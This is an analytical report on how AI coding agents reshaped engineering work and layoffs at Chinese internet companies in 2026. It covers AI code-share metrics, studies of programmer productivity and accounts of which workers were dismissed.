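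The new title came with little training. Han Zhi, whose employer suddenly made her a full-stack engineer, had almost no time to study before taking sole responsibility for the front end, back end and testing of a project with a fixed release date. Jiang Tong, a ByteDance programmer who also had to start writing front-end code, taught himself after work by reading the AI's code line by line and asking it about whatever he didn't understand.

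One Alibaba development department tried to take programmers out of the development process. In May its head told each team to put aside everything that wasn't urgent and build an agent. Product managers would then take their requests directly to the agent, which programmers could improve without touching the code. The head also hinted that the better teams would take over the weaker teams' agents by October. Jiemian found that other large firms ran similar internal contests, setting teams severe targets and letting the winners carry on with 70 or 80 per cent of the previous staff, or even half.

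Firms also formed small groups, each working on a single new project. Wang Yue, a product manager at ByteDance, was developing an AI product for business customers as an internal start-up, and his group worked without designers or testers from the start. At Meituan, senior managers personally led AI projects.

An engineer who goes by Hyrule Coder told Time Weekly that three full-stack engineers with AI could do work that used to take eight people. He said companies once kept a dozen or more contractors and junior programmers for routine jobs such as promotional pages and internal forms, and could now give those jobs to AI agents and have a few engineers review the results. Chen Cheng, who led a team of more than ten at another internet company, thought one or two people could now do its work. In *这个专业塌得有点惨*, the blogger Jiubian (2026) described long desks at big companies where a whole team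 used to sit and only two or three people remain. These are estimates and impressions. Chen's company didn't test whether two people would be enough, because it was closing his team's business, which barely broke even.

A smaller team also needs less management. Much of a middle manager's job was to divide a request among specialists, coordinate their schedules and collect their progress reports. If one engineer handles the whole request, most of that work disappears. Jobs outside engineering are blurring too. Caixin Global (2026) describes product managers learning to code and copywriters taking on visual design.

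Job cuts sometimes came before the reorganisation. Zhang Rui managed nearly a hundred people at an internet company that told him, before the Lunar New Year in February, to dismiss almost a quarter of them. Some of his staff were using coding agents on their own initiative, but the company had not begun to set up new tools, teams or ways of working together. After the cuts, he had to cancel some projects and reassign others, and the remaining staff used AI as much as they could because there were too few of them to do the work without it.

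### What the AI code share measures

In the second half of 2025, AI wrote 20 to 30 per cent of new code at most large Chinese internet companies. 晚点LatePost reports that the share reached as much as 90 per cent at some of them in 2026, and attributes the rise to better Chinese coding models. Li Hao saw the share at Meituan rise from 10 per cent to between 70 and 80 per cent in the two weeks after the order to use AI. Jiubian gives a second-hand figure of 80 per cent for Tencent. Google reported a similar share, about 75 per cent, in April 2026, up from 15 per cent two years earlier.

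The AI code share is the proportion of a company's new code that AI wrote. It can rise steeply even if programmers write as much code by hand as before. If a programmer keeps writing 1,000 lines a week by hand and an agent adds 9,000, the share is 90 per cent. The agent's 9,000 lines could be a valuable new product or a clumsy version of something a careful programmer would have written in 500.

The measure also covers only the writing of code. Suppose coding took up 65 per cent of Wang Guangyan's old working day, the middle of the range he gave. If AI then wrote nine-tenths of the code instantly and without mistakes, he would still have a little over 40 per cent of his former work to do, not counting time spent checking the AI's code. A 90 per cent code share therefore doesn't mean a company can manage with a tenth of its programmers.

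The share of code written by AI is itself open to dispute. An internet company in Shenzhen introduced a system to measure this share for each programmer and set a minimum of 80 per cent, with consequences for the quarterly review. Liu Ming, a pseudonymous developer there, told Vista that programmers posted screenshots in the system's chat group every day, demanding to know why it had classed their AI-written code as handwritten. Whoever builds such a system has to decide how to classify a line that an AI drafted and a person corrected, or one that somebody copied from a chatbot in another window. Companies can classify such lines differently, so comparisons between them are doubtful. Once the share affects pay, programmers also have a reason to ask an agent for changes they could make faster by hand.

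### Writing down one's own job

Liu, a 26-year-old contractor in Hangzhou who gave only her surname, saw Skills as a risk to workers' jobs. She worked at a large internet company that ordered its staff to use AI tools, including OpenClaw, and began dismissing contractors in March without announcing it. In Reuters' *China Inc Deploys ‘Quiet’ Layoffs As AI Adoption Outpaces Job Creation* (2026), she said that people "can basically be fired" once they have written all their workflows into OpenClaw.

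An experienced employee is hard to replace partly because she knows things nobody has written down, such as which figures in the weekly report are usually wrong, which customer needs a phone call instead of an email, and what to do when the system rejects an order. A newcomer would need months to learn this, and the company would make mistakes in the meantime. Once she puts the steps and exceptions into a Skill, an agent can carry out the routine cases straight away and a lower-paid colleague can handle the rest. This makes her employer less dependent on her and weakens her position, especially if she has written the instructions well.

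AI now routinely drafts press releases at several large companies. One department built a Skill to write them, and its staff now supply the angle and the facts and check the finished text, an employee told Caijing Gushihui. Futurism, citing interviews by MIT Technology Review, reports that Chinese bosses have told workers to document their workflows in detail so that agents such as OpenClaw can eventually take over particular tasks.

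Contractors are especially exposed to this because firms tend to give them the repetitive tasks that are easiest to describe in writing, and can end the arrangement without reducing their published headcount. Still, Liu was describing what she saw and feared. She did not know how many people her company had dismissed, and the order of events doesn't prove that their Skills had replaced them.

A written procedure is also useful only if an agent can follow it. Zhang Lan, a pseudonymous non-technical employee at a live-streaming company, told 第一财经 that engineers there gave weekly AI training, but that it had little to do with his work and rarely led to a Skill worth sharing. An employee in his position has complied with the order without becoming much easier to replace.

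He Chuan, an engineer at Alibaba, is building an internal coding agent meant to take a request from the first description to release. He told 晚点LatePost that the agent will hasten the end of his own job if it succeeds. If it fails, he will have no AI project to show his boss. Several other teams at Alibaba are building much the same thing.

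## How much more can a programmer produce with AI?

None of the studies of programmers' output finds anything close to a hundredfold gain, though IANS's August report included the claim that a company with 50 programmers now has the productivity of 5,000. One software company set out to double the number of code changes per programmer and did so within ten months, but researchers attribute a gain of only about 50% to AI. Gains in finished software are usually smaller than gains in code, because programmers do a lot besides writing code.

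### Fifty programmers and 5,000

The claim conflicts with other figures in the same IANS report. IANS wrote that engineers now complete month-long projects in a week, which is a little over four times as fast and would make 50 programmers equal to about 220. It also wrote that each programmer directs hundreds of AI systems and that one AI agent can replace 100 people. If both were true, 50 programmers with only 100 agents each would do the work of 500,000 people, and each programmer would have less than five minutes per agent in an eight-hour day.

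A hundredfold gain on a single task is possible, but it doesn't mean a programmer can do a whole job a hundred times faster. The economist Mert Demirer told MIT Sloan that developers say they can do a day's work in minutes. Doing eight hours' work in five minutes would be a gain of almost a hundred times. The programmer Zhang Yufei told Nanfengchuang that in March 2025 he watched Claude Code take ten minutes to build a website that would have taken him a month or two.

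### The time-share calculation

Suppose an engineer spends 30 per cent of her time coding, and AI makes the coding ten times faster. Coding now takes 3 per cent of her original time and everything else still takes 70 per cent, so she finishes the same work in 73 per cent of the time. She can produce 1 ÷ 0.73, or about 1.37 times as much. Even if coding took no time at all, she would produce only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.43 times as much.

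Computer scientists know this as Amdahl's law. If *p* is the share of the work that gets faster and *s* is how many times faster it gets, then:

gain in output = 1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p* ÷ *s*)

The gain depends heavily on the share of time a programmer spends coding. Wang Guangyan, the back-end engineer Jiemian interviewed, used to spend about 65 per cent of his day coding, so he has more to gain than the engineer in the example. A tenfold speed-up in coding would multiply his output by 2.4, and instant coding would multiply it by 2.9.

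To produce a hundred times as much, a programmer would have to finish 40 hours of work in 24 minutes, including meetings, questions to customers and checks on the AI's code.

### When agents also test, review and plan

By late 2026 coding agents could turn a request into tested code ready for approval, including for jobs that used to take a programmer days. Zhou Ziyou, a pseudonymous Chinese developer who works abroad and also runs a small company, told Jiemian that he sometimes gives his agents only a customer chat log, then reviews the code they send back. David Heinemeier Hansson, who created the web framework Ruby on Rails, had kept writing code by hand until early 2026. On 23 September he announced that his company no longer normally did so.

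This changes the calculation because a larger share of the work gets faster. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 hours of an engineer's old work included 30 hours of coding, 25 of testing and debugging, 10 of reviewing colleagues' code, 15 of planning and 20 of talking to colleagues and customers. The table shows what happens as AI makes one task after another ten times faster.

| Work that becomes ten times faster | Hours left of the original 100 | Gain in output |
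|---|---|---|
| Coding | 73 | 1.4 times |
| Coding and testing | 50.5 | 2.0 times |
| Coding, testing and reviewing | 41.5 | 2.4 times |
| Coding, testing, reviewing and planning | 28 | 3.6 times |
| Everything, including conversations | 10 | 10 times |

Speeding up the later tasks adds more to the gain. Planning took half as many hours as coding, but speeding it up raises the gain from 2.4-fold to 3.6-fold because planning is by then a large part of the remaining hours. An engineer whose agents can plan and review may therefore gain far more than one whose agents only write code. But as long as she spends 20 hours in conversation, her gain can't exceed fivefold, however fast the agents are.

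Agents also create work. If she needs ten hours to check their output, the 28 hours in the fourth row become 38 and the gain falls from 3.6 to 2.6.

One way to save that time is to let AI do the checking as well. Intercom, which makes customer-service software, began doing this in 2026, according to *2×* (2026), a post on the blog of its AI product, Fin. Within a few weeks, AI was approving 19.2 per cent of all code changes with no human reviewer. These changes took a median of about 15 minutes to go through, compared with 76 minutes across the company. Intercom had started with the least risky changes, and 86 per cent of those that AI approved were 20 lines or shorter, so people were still doing the reviews that take them longest.

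### A company that ordered its programmers to double their output

The most detailed company study, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), followed 802 developers at a mid-sized firm that sells software to other businesses, from January 2024 to April 2026. The researchers agreed to keep the firm anonymous and do not give its country, so the study can't count as evidence about China.

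In June 2025 the firm's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a proposed change to the company's code, which colleagues normally review before merging. The firm did not limit spending on AI tools. Its active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many.

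Other changes at the firm could have caused part of that rise, so He and colleagues compared how each developer's output changed after starting to use AI with the change among co-workers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate is that AI raised output 1.46 times by April 2026. Only about 12 per cent came when a developer first took up the tools. The rest built up over months of use, though productive developers may also have used AI more.

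The firm did not choose at random who would start using AI and when, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Estimates of the average effect from other statistical methods range from 14 to 42 per cent, and those from the two most cautious methods are not statistically distinguishable from zero by the usual standard. But the developers don't seem to have reached the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

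Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in codebases the firm had started since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, an estimate too uncertain to distinguish from zero. Alibaba, Baidu and Meituan all run services that date from long before 2022, so their engineers may gain less from AI on those systems than on a new app.

Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The firm's pull requests tripled while the number of people reviewing them grew by half. The share that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, and the share on which a reviewer commented fell from 39 to 21 per cent. Meanwhile, the share that received an automated review rose from 19 to 84 per cent. Some of the extra output may therefore have come from less careful checking. The firm did not have to undo a larger share of changes afterwards, but the researchers had no records of the faults customers encountered.

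Spending on Claude Code rose about twentyfold between July 2025 and April 2026, from $42 to $856 per developer per month, while pull requests per developer rose 1.7-fold.

### From code to finished software

A pull request is only a change to code. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked the gain through to published software, using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similar one who had been about as active in the same week a year earlier. Comparing users and non-users at the same time would have been misleading, because many apparent non-users were using AI privately.

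Developers who had adopted every successive type of AI tool, from autocomplete to agents that work alone, produced 17.3 times as many lines of code as before. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes) and 2.5 times as many pull requests. But they worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases, the numbered versions that users can install.

Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by human bottlenecks. People still have to review the code, combine it with other code and decide when it is ready. The researchers estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output and human effort, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula for a stage of production that depends equally on code *C* and human effort *H*, this gives:

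output = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3)

If code and human effort both start at 1, doubling the code while effort stays the same raises output by 21 per cent, and an unlimited supply of code raises it by only 26 per cent. The equal weights are illustrative, but with any weights the gain has an upper limit unless people also put in more effort or AI takes over their part of the work.

Users did not benefit much from the extra software either. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces the researchers examined, including Apple's and Google's, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise. The study doesn't cover software that companies build for internal use, where a small tool can be valuable without reaching the public. Counting releases would also miss any increase in the number of improvements each release contains.

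### The Ant Group experiment and other early results

One of the first large studies of AI coding took place at Ant Group, a Chinese financial technology company. In September 2023 Ant gave an AI assistant called CodeFuse to 335 programmers in two departments. *Generative AI and labour productivity* (Gambacorta, Qiu and colleagues, 2024), a Bank for International Settlements paper, compared them with 884 programmers in other departments whom Ant had not told about the tool. After matching for experience, grade and past output, the paper found that programmers with CodeFuse produced 55 per cent more lines of code.

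The gain went mainly to junior staff, whom Gambacorta and colleagues defined as people with a year's experience or less. Their output rose by 67 per cent, while the rise among everyone else was too small to distinguish from chance. Senior programmers asked CodeFuse for help about 70 per cent less often than juniors but accepted its suggestions at about the same rate, so the researchers concluded that the seniors gained less because they used it less.

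Lines of code were a weak measure even then, and agents have since made them weaker. An Ant employee wrote the paper with three others, and one passage appears to swap the results of the two groups. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2026) has a stronger design. It covers trials at Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company, which gave a similar autocomplete tool to randomly selected developers. Across 4,867 developers, those with the tool completed 26 per cent more tasks, though the margin of error puts the figure anywhere from about 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers again gained more.

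Later research contradicts this. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* (2026) describes a study that estimated a gain of 3.6 per cent by the end of 2024. Experienced programmers accounted for all of it, although beginners used AI for more of their code. At the firm that ordered a doubling, junior and senior engineers gained similar amounts, and managers, some of whom had returned to coding, gained the most. These studies define experience and output differently, so they don't settle whether AI helps beginners or experienced programmers more.

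The trial that sceptics often cite is now a poor guide to how AI affects programmers' productivity. In that trial, run by the research group METR in early 2025, AI made experienced open-source developers about 20 per cent slower. METR began a new trial with better tools in August 2025, but many developers refused to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. This made the new estimate of AI's benefit unreliable and probably too low (METR, 2026).

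### Two case studies from China

Two short case studies from the University of Hong Kong give figures for whole projects in China in 2026. Neither has a comparison group.

The first is about the Chinese arm of the sports retailer Decathlon, which has about 150 digital staff. In 2025 its managers hoped that AI would make software delivery two to five times as productive. *Compressing Coordination with AI at Decathlon China* (Gong and Xiao, 2026) reports that coding and testing became 20 to 40 per cent more efficient over the next year, but the company delivered its projects only 10 to 15 per cent faster. Engineers were spending much of the week clarifying requirements, attending meetings and waiting for other teams.

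Decathlon then tried handing more of the process to AI. Staff set up four agents in OpenClaw as a product manager, an engineer, a designer and a tester, and asked them to update a customer survey. The agents and staff had a usable prototype after five and a half hours, including setup and debugging. The normal process would have taken four to six weeks. In working hours, that is roughly 30 to 45 times faster, the largest reported gain for a Chinese project. But this compares a prototype with a finished update, and most of the four to six weeks would have gone on meetings and handovers.

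The second company, Tapread, runs the overseas web-novel service of the Chinese reading company Qimao. *Tapread* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company's nine engineers used to complete five to eight requests a month. After a reorganisation that began in October 2025, they completed 20 to 25, about three and a half times as many. Medium-sized jobs took one to three days instead of one or two weeks.

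AI was only part of the reason. Tapread had put every request in one queue, so a day's work could take two or three weeks to deliver. It then let product and operations staff build simple tools with AI, gave medium-sized jobs to single engineers, and kept the full procedure for payments and other risky systems. Counting requests also gives a small script the same weight as a major feature. Gong and colleagues list no production incidents before or after the change, although they describe a hastily built tool that went down after launch. The team restored the earlier version within five minutes.

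### What managers and engineers report

Most people inside the industry describe gains of two to five times. A former ByteDance product manager, now an executive at an AI start-up, told 36Kr that his team builds a product demo in two weeks, compared with two months at ByteDance. That is about four times as fast, close to the IANS report's figure of a month's work done in a week. However, he was comparing a giant company with a small one, and he attributed part of the gain to information passing through fewer layers of people.

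The head of a software company told 36Kr that AI had made coding five times as efficient, and that he wanted to expand the business fivefold instead of dismissing four-fifths of his programmers. Faster coding alone wouldn't increase their output fivefold, because programmers also do other work. If they had spent 65 per cent of their time coding, they could now produce about twice as much. If they had spent 30 per cent, they could produce only about 1.3 times as much.

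Yu Min, the Chinese engineer at Amazon in Seattle, told Nanfengchuang that code that took him four days half a year earlier now takes him one or two. Each member of his team used to submit one or two pieces of code a day and now submits four to six. Zhu Kexin, another Amazon programmer, said some projects that would once have had ten people now get five. If those five finish on time, each is doing twice as much work.

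A few estimates are much higher. Chen Cheng thinks one or two people could replace his team of more than ten, which implies at least a fivefold gain. Zhou Ziyou, the developer with his own two-person company, is confident that he can match a traditional team of 10 to 20 people who don't use AI. He has not tested this against such a team, but he has seen his company deliver several times as much in 2025 as in earlier years without hiring anyone. The top of his estimate is a fifth of the gain that IANS reported.

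Some of the extra output is of little use. Lin Yue, a back-end engineer at the travel company Ctrip, told 36Kr that Ctrip went from releasing a new version of its main app every two weeks to releasing one every week, while he worked until 10:30 at night. Product managers sent more and more requests, often for small changes such as new wording on a banner or an advertisement that offered a discount for points instead of free cancellation. The company tested these changes on customers, and Lin said few of the changes did better than what they replaced.

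## Which workers lost their jobs, and how were they chosen?

Front-end engineers, testers and contractors come up most often in accounts of the 2026 job cuts at Chinese internet companies. The cuts also reached back-end engineers, product staff and people with top performance ratings. In the few accounts that describe the selection, managers received a quota from their superiors and had to choose whom to cut. Companies confirmed very little of this. 晚点LatePost reported that, as of 1 July, no Chinese company had publicly announced layoffs because of AI. Most of the evidence therefore comes from workers, managers and recruiters who each saw a small part of what happened.

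LatePost and 36Kr describe seven dismissals from May and June in some detail.

| Notified | Worker | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-May | Lin Yue, back-end engineer, Ctrip | one year in the job |
| May | Li Chuan, front-end engineer, Baidu | joined as a graduate in 2025 |
| May | Cang Shu, Meituan | in charge of almost all his group's core projects |
| 8 June | Engineer, Shopee | top of her team's ratings every year |
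| 11 June | Front-end engineer, Fliggy | ten years' experience |
| 17 June | Back-end engineer, Meituan | four years there, his first job |
| June | Zhao Shu, front-end engineer, Shanghai | back from maternity leave since 2025 |

Reporters sought out the workers in these seven cases, and according to 36Kr's headline, AI cut the well paid and highly rated first. The cases can show that a good rating or ten years' experience didn't guarantee that a worker would keep their job, but not how often such workers were laid off.

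### What Meituan and Xiaomi confirmed

In late May, chat screenshots spread on Chinese social media claiming that Meituan would cut up to half of its product roles by the end of June and make deep cuts in other departments. *For China's tech workers, AI 'optimisation' sounds like 'unemployment'* (Chen, 2026) reports that Meituan quickly denied the claim. Even so, when a friend asked one employee whether he had survived the latest round, he replied that he didn't know whether he would be next.

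Meituan told Caixin in July that fewer than 2,000 employees had actually left in the previous two months, out of a workforce of about 110,000 (*美团回应多业务线集中裁员*, 2026). Employees told the magazine that the cuts had begun in early May and covered core businesses such as restaurant vouchers, quick delivery of shop goods and advertising. Caixin called it Meituan's largest staff adjustment in recent years.

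The company's figure and the workers' accounts can both be true if the cuts were concentrated in a small part of the company. The Meituan back-end engineer in the table said that 30 per cent of his department got notice. If every affected department lost that share, 2,000 departures would mean that those departments had about 6,700 people in total, or 6 per cent of the company.

The figure also leaves out contractors, who don't count as employees, and people who moved to other departments. One employee told Caixin that his group, in a non-core business, lost 20 per cent of its people to layoffs while another 60 per cent were transferred. The wording is loose too. A company of 110,000 that loses 11 per cent of its staff a year through ordinary turnover would see about 2,000 people leave in any two months, so Meituan probably meant only those it had dismissed.

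The total also doesn't settle the rumour about product roles, because Meituan didn't give Caixin a breakdown by job. If half of the product staff left, there could have been fewer than 4,000 of them to begin with.

Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, admitted only to "normal" team adjustments and denied any large-scale layoffs. *小米分批持续裁员* (2026) reported that employees told Caixin the cuts had been going on for months. The cuts began in March and affected research and development, testing, product and marketing jobs, according to Leida Finance's *小米被曝裁员* (2026), which draws on the Caixin report. A Beijing employee said managers in his department started discussing terms with people in April, and most of those people left in June. The Hong Kong Economic Journal's *美團小米傳大規模裁員* (2026) reported that the cuts were still under way in July.

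Xiaomi's accounts show 55,994 full-time employees at the end of March, 537 fewer than three months earlier. Research and development staff grew by 591 over that period, while the rest of the workforce shrank by 1,128. The figures cover only the first month of the reported cuts and don't include the June departures.

### Front-end engineers and testers

A personnel officer at an internet company told 36Kr that product and engineering teams were almost always cut first, especially front-end developers and testers. A senior manager at a large Chinese financial technology company told Reuters that every big tech firm in the country was restructuring and that AI had largely replaced front-end and marketing jobs (*China Inc deploys 'quiet' layoffs as Beijing promotes AI adoption*, The Manila Times, 2026). One anonymous manager can't know what every firm is doing, but the claim about front-end work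 matches what engineers elsewhere describe.

Zhao Shu's case shows the reason most clearly. She had stopped getting requests as back-end engineers took over her pages, and her company laid her off one evening shortly before the Dragon Boat Festival in June. She was angry, because she thought her performance was decent and knew she wasn't the most expensive person on the team. She had struggled to combine work with caring for her child after her maternity leave. When she was laid off, she had just decided to compete as hard as anyone once she moved to a new product.

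Li Chuan, a front-end developer at Baidu, concluded that his job was in danger after the Chinese model GLM-5.1 came out in April. In May his name was on the layoff list. He had wanted to work in front-end development because anyone could see the result, and at New Year he used to tell his family to open the Baidu app and look at what he had made.

Some front-end engineers stayed with their employers but moved into different roles. Wang Yonghong, deputy general manager of a health-management company in Beijing and a programmer for many years, told Time Weekly that he had seen front-end engineers become product managers and back-end engineers become full-stack engineers.

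There is less evidence about testers. None of the seven people in the table is known to be a tester, so the evidence comes only from the personnel officer's remark and from the Xiaomi employees who listed testing among the jobs cut. Companies have an obvious reason to cut testers, though, because coding agents test their own code.

Back-end engineers were also at risk, even though they had taken over front-end work. Two of the seven dismissed workers were back-end engineers, and Li Hao, the veteran back-end engineer at Meituan, expected to be gone by August.

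### Product, operations and marketing staff

Programmers were the first to lose their jobs, while product and operations staff were mostly still worrying about losing theirs, according to 36Kr. But some of them were leaving too. A Meituan chat group for user-growth staff once had several hundred members and had shrunk to about half that size by early July. Some members may have left because they changed teams, so the drop isn't a count of dismissals.

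Changes in product managers' work also made some of them easier to do without. An intern on a tech company's AI video project found that product managers there now had to learn AI coding tools and add code to the product directly, according to Global Neighbours' *How AI Is Rewiring White-Collar Work in China*. If one person can both decide on a feature and build a first version, a company may want fewer people who only decide on features.

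IANS reported cuts of 30 to 50 per cent in travel and some other divisions. The engineer at Fliggy, Alibaba's travel service, said half the desks in his team's area were empty by the time he left, which fits the upper end of that range. But he was describing only one engineering team, and some of the people who had used those desks may have moved elsewhere in Alibaba.

### Beginners and mid-level programmers

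Ctrip accepted fewer than 500 of several thousand applicants the year it hired Lin Yue, who got a place in the hotel department, its most profitable. He earned 25,000 yuan (about $3,600) a month. In mid-May his team leader called him into a meeting room and told him he was on the layoff list. Lin had been expecting cuts for weeks and felt calm, but his hands began to shake when he reached the door of the personnel office.

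36Kr gives two reasons why someone like Lin was an obvious choice for dismissal. Severance rises with length of service, so a junior is cheap to dismiss. Older employees also know the business better, so they can better judge what to ask the AI for and what its changes might break. Neither reason comes from Ctrip, and research on programmers' output doesn't settle whether the second is right.

There are signs of the same pattern abroad. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, a Stanford University paper cited by 36Kr, found that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 fell by almost 20 per cent between its late-2022 peak and September 2025. Time Weekly quotes a Tsinghua University figure, an "AI replacement rate" of 87 per cent for junior programming jobs. It doesn't define the rate, which shouldn't be read as the share of juniors who have lost their jobs.

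Fei Zhaojun's company in Beijing laid him off with about 160 colleagues two weeks after his boss asked whether AI could replace coders (Chan and Fu, 2026, *His boss asked if AI could replace human coders*). Until recently, Fei had doubted that AI could program perfectly, while his bosses thought it was close enough. He now believes mid-level coders are replaceable in most cases. At 40, he was also well past the 35-year threshold, so his age may also have counted against him. Chan and Fu don't name the company or say what the other 160 did, and some of them may not have been programmers.

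A headhunter who has recruited for internet companies for almost ten years, and who used the pseudonym Qiu Yuewen, described a similar market to Jiemian. Seven or eight years ago, he said, a Java programmer at Alibaba's grade P7, an experienced engineer below the senior ranks, was very easy to place. In 2026 companies no longer paid headhunters to find one. Job seekers told Jiemian that employers would now pay for people with deep experience in a particular field or unusual promise, such as new graduates of Tsinghua or Peking University, and were less and less interested in anyone in between. Hyrule Coder, the engineer who spoke to Time Weekly, compared the result to a dumbbell, because the skilled workers in the middle, who used to write ordinary business code to order, were disappearing fastest.

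This seems to conflict with the account of juniors as the easiest to cut. Part of the explanation may be that dismissing and hiring are different decisions. Lin was cheap to dismiss, whereas a P7 engineer looking for work is expensive to hire and may offer little that a cheaper colleague with an AI agent can't. Still, people in the industry readily explain why almost any kind of programmer would be cut, so their explanations don't help much in predicting who will lose their job next.

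Several people told Jiemian that AI might even be good for programmers over 35, partly because they had never expected a long career and so had less to lose. Wang Guangyan, the back-end engineer, added that AI made people's own contribution easier to see. Fei's experience is a reason to doubt that this helps much when a company needs to cut staff.

### When a good rating stopped helping

Cang Shu had good reason to feel safe at Meituan. ByteDance had hired him out of university on a special high-pay offer, and after he moved to Meituan, his group gave him almost all its core projects. He was due for promotion in 2026. Half an hour before work one Friday in May, his department called everyone to a meeting, where a personnel officer announced the cuts. His group lost nearly everyone. He told 36Kr that it still existed on paper but had nobody in it. In the group next to his, the two people who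 lost their jobs had both been rated "exceeds expectations" the year before.

A performance rating compares people within a team, so a high rating gives a worker no advantage if the company decides it no longer needs the team.

Ratings can also reflect a manager's needs. He Chuan, the Alibaba engineer building a coding agent, said his boss was for now giving good ratings to people on the older products to keep them calm, while pushing everyone else to find something new to do with AI. A high rating like this is a poor guide to whether the employee's job will exist in a year.

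High pay can also count against people. The Beijing employee of Xiaomi said his department had to cut its labour costs, not its headcount, by about 20 per cent. Suppose a team has two engineers on 50,000 yuan a month and six on 25,000, a total of 250,000. Its manager can save 20 per cent by dismissing one of the higher-paid engineers or two of the lower-paid ones. A manager who wants to keep as many people as possible will dismiss the higher-paid engineer. If the quota were based on headcount, the same manager might dismiss the newest junior, whose severance would cost the least.

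Working on AI did not guarantee that employees would keep their jobs either. LatePost found that employees widely saw using AI to replace somebody else as the best reason for a company to keep them. Gao Hong, a front-end engineer at the shopping platform Shopee, started working on AI a year before most of them. In the spring of 2025, her boss saw the risk to front-end work and had the team build AI agents. She worked on one from the beginning, collecting data from users and designing the tests that measured its performance. Shopee dismissed her after a run of good ratings. She may be the Shopee engineer in the table.

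### A manager with a quota

Zhang Rui, the technical manager who had to dismiss almost a quarter of his nearly one hundred staff, spent the Lunar New Year holiday deciding who would go. The order surprised him because all the company's businesses were still profitable, and in earlier layoffs it had given him more warning and a lower number to cut. Some departments were losing close to half their people.

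Zhang told LatePost that he considered each person's performance and potential, whether they had already made AI part of their work, and how alert they were to new technology. Past performance is on file, but managers judge the rest largely by impression. The company had not yet reorganised around AI, so Zhang was judging people on what they had taught themselves in their own time. A good engineer with young children might have had less time for that.

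In the first weeks after the holiday, Zhang and a personnel officer spent two days in a small meeting room, calling in about two dozen people one at a time to discuss terms, handover and compensation. Some couldn't understand the decision, and some broke down. One, an only child with sick parents, begged to keep the job. Zhang could only tell them there was nothing he could do. The company never sent an email explaining the cuts, and the news passed down from manager to manager.

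Zhang thought the cuts were too aggressive, but at Meituan, some middle managers proposed cutting a larger share of their staff than their superiors had asked for, according to 36Kr. A manager who ran a smaller team with more AI could present this as an achievement. These longer lists may be one reason the cuts varied so much between departments, and they make the original quotas a poor guide to how many people lost their jobs. 36Kr doesn't report the quotas or how many managers exceeded them.

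These managers' reasoning also made the token rankings and AI dashboards matter more. An employee whose manager treated heavy AI use as a sign of promise had good reason to increase their token count before the next layoff list. None of the accounts compares AI use between those who left and those who stayed, so it is unclear whether heavy use protected anyone's job.

### Quiet layoffs and the last day of June

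Chinese companies could shrink without dismissing anyone. They stopped hiring, let fixed-term contracts run out, and closed or merged businesses and transferred only some of the staff. Li Hao's contract with Meituan, agreed years earlier, was due to end in late July, and he assumed the company wouldn't renew it. If he was right, he would leave without being put on a layoff list or called to a dismissal meeting.

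An engineer in Alibaba's cloud division told Reuters that AI had already led to staff reductions in parts of the company, and expected them to continue through gradual cuts and departures rather than one mass layoff. The financial technology manager said private companies would have to tolerate some inefficiency because mass layoffs could cause "social instability" and have political consequences.

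A company can also shrink gradually by not replacing people who leave. If 10 per cent of a team of 100 leave each year and none are replaced, 81 people remain after two years, and the company has cut 19 jobs without laying anyone off.

Much of the harm falls on new graduates, who don't appear in layoff counts if they never get an offer. He Shujing, an analyst at the consultancy Plenum, expected gains from AI to reduce the need for new staff while large companies stayed cautious about direct cuts. One graduate who had just been through the spring 2026 recruitment season told Jiemian that the previous year's advice was already useless. If applicants weren't a close match for the job, interviewers asked them extremely hard questions to test whether they could solve unfamiliar problems. Time Weekly found that many software teams were taking on more student interns and advertising fewer basic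 jobs for experienced workers. Interns cost less and, the newspaper was told, are keener and easier to manage.

Many of the companies that dismissed people chose 30 June as the workers' last day, and "630" became a popular search term on social media. According to 36Kr, Chinese firms customarily replace staff at the end of June, and many workers who had received notice in May or early June left then. The shared date therefore doesn't show that companies coordinated their cuts, but it made separate decisions look like one event. By late June, people online were predicting "mass layoffs on 6.30" and cuts of 10 per cent across ByteDance, Alibaba and Meituan. 智东西's *超12万人被裁！AI“血洗”科技圈* (2026) repeats these rumours without confirming them.

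Employers didn't say who had been laid off, so workers found out by accident. Lin Yue didn't realise that two front-end engineers he often dealt with had gone until he got his own notice and saw that their profile pictures in the company's messaging system had turned grey.

After Tencent's 28th-anniversary staff meeting in November, a rumour spread that the company planned to cut half its workforce. A person close to the company told Sina Tech that this was false, according to TechNode's *Source close to Tencent denies rumor of 50% layoffs* (2026). The figure may have come from management's remark that about half of employees were making existing businesses more efficient while the other half explored products built around AI. An anonymous source is weaker evidence than a company statement, but the explanation is plausible. The denial doesn't rule out smaller cuts, particularly among managers,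 since Tencent's executives also called for fewer layers of management.

### Contractors first

Companies can let contractors go with even less publicity, and several accounts suggest they did so early. The cuts Liu described at her client company in Hangzhou began in March, two months before most reported dismissals of permanent staff.

Qiu, the headhunter, said that companies first replace permanent staff with contractors and then replace the contractors with AI. Large internet companies were sharply cutting their permanent front-line posts, he said, and they and many second-tier firms were using large numbers of contractors for basic work such as testing, front-end development and data labelling. Outside staffing and project firms also now did almost all the hiring of ordinary Java programmers. These are some of the tasks that coding agents do best. A company that has already given such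 work to contractors can hand it to an agent without dismissing any of its own employees.

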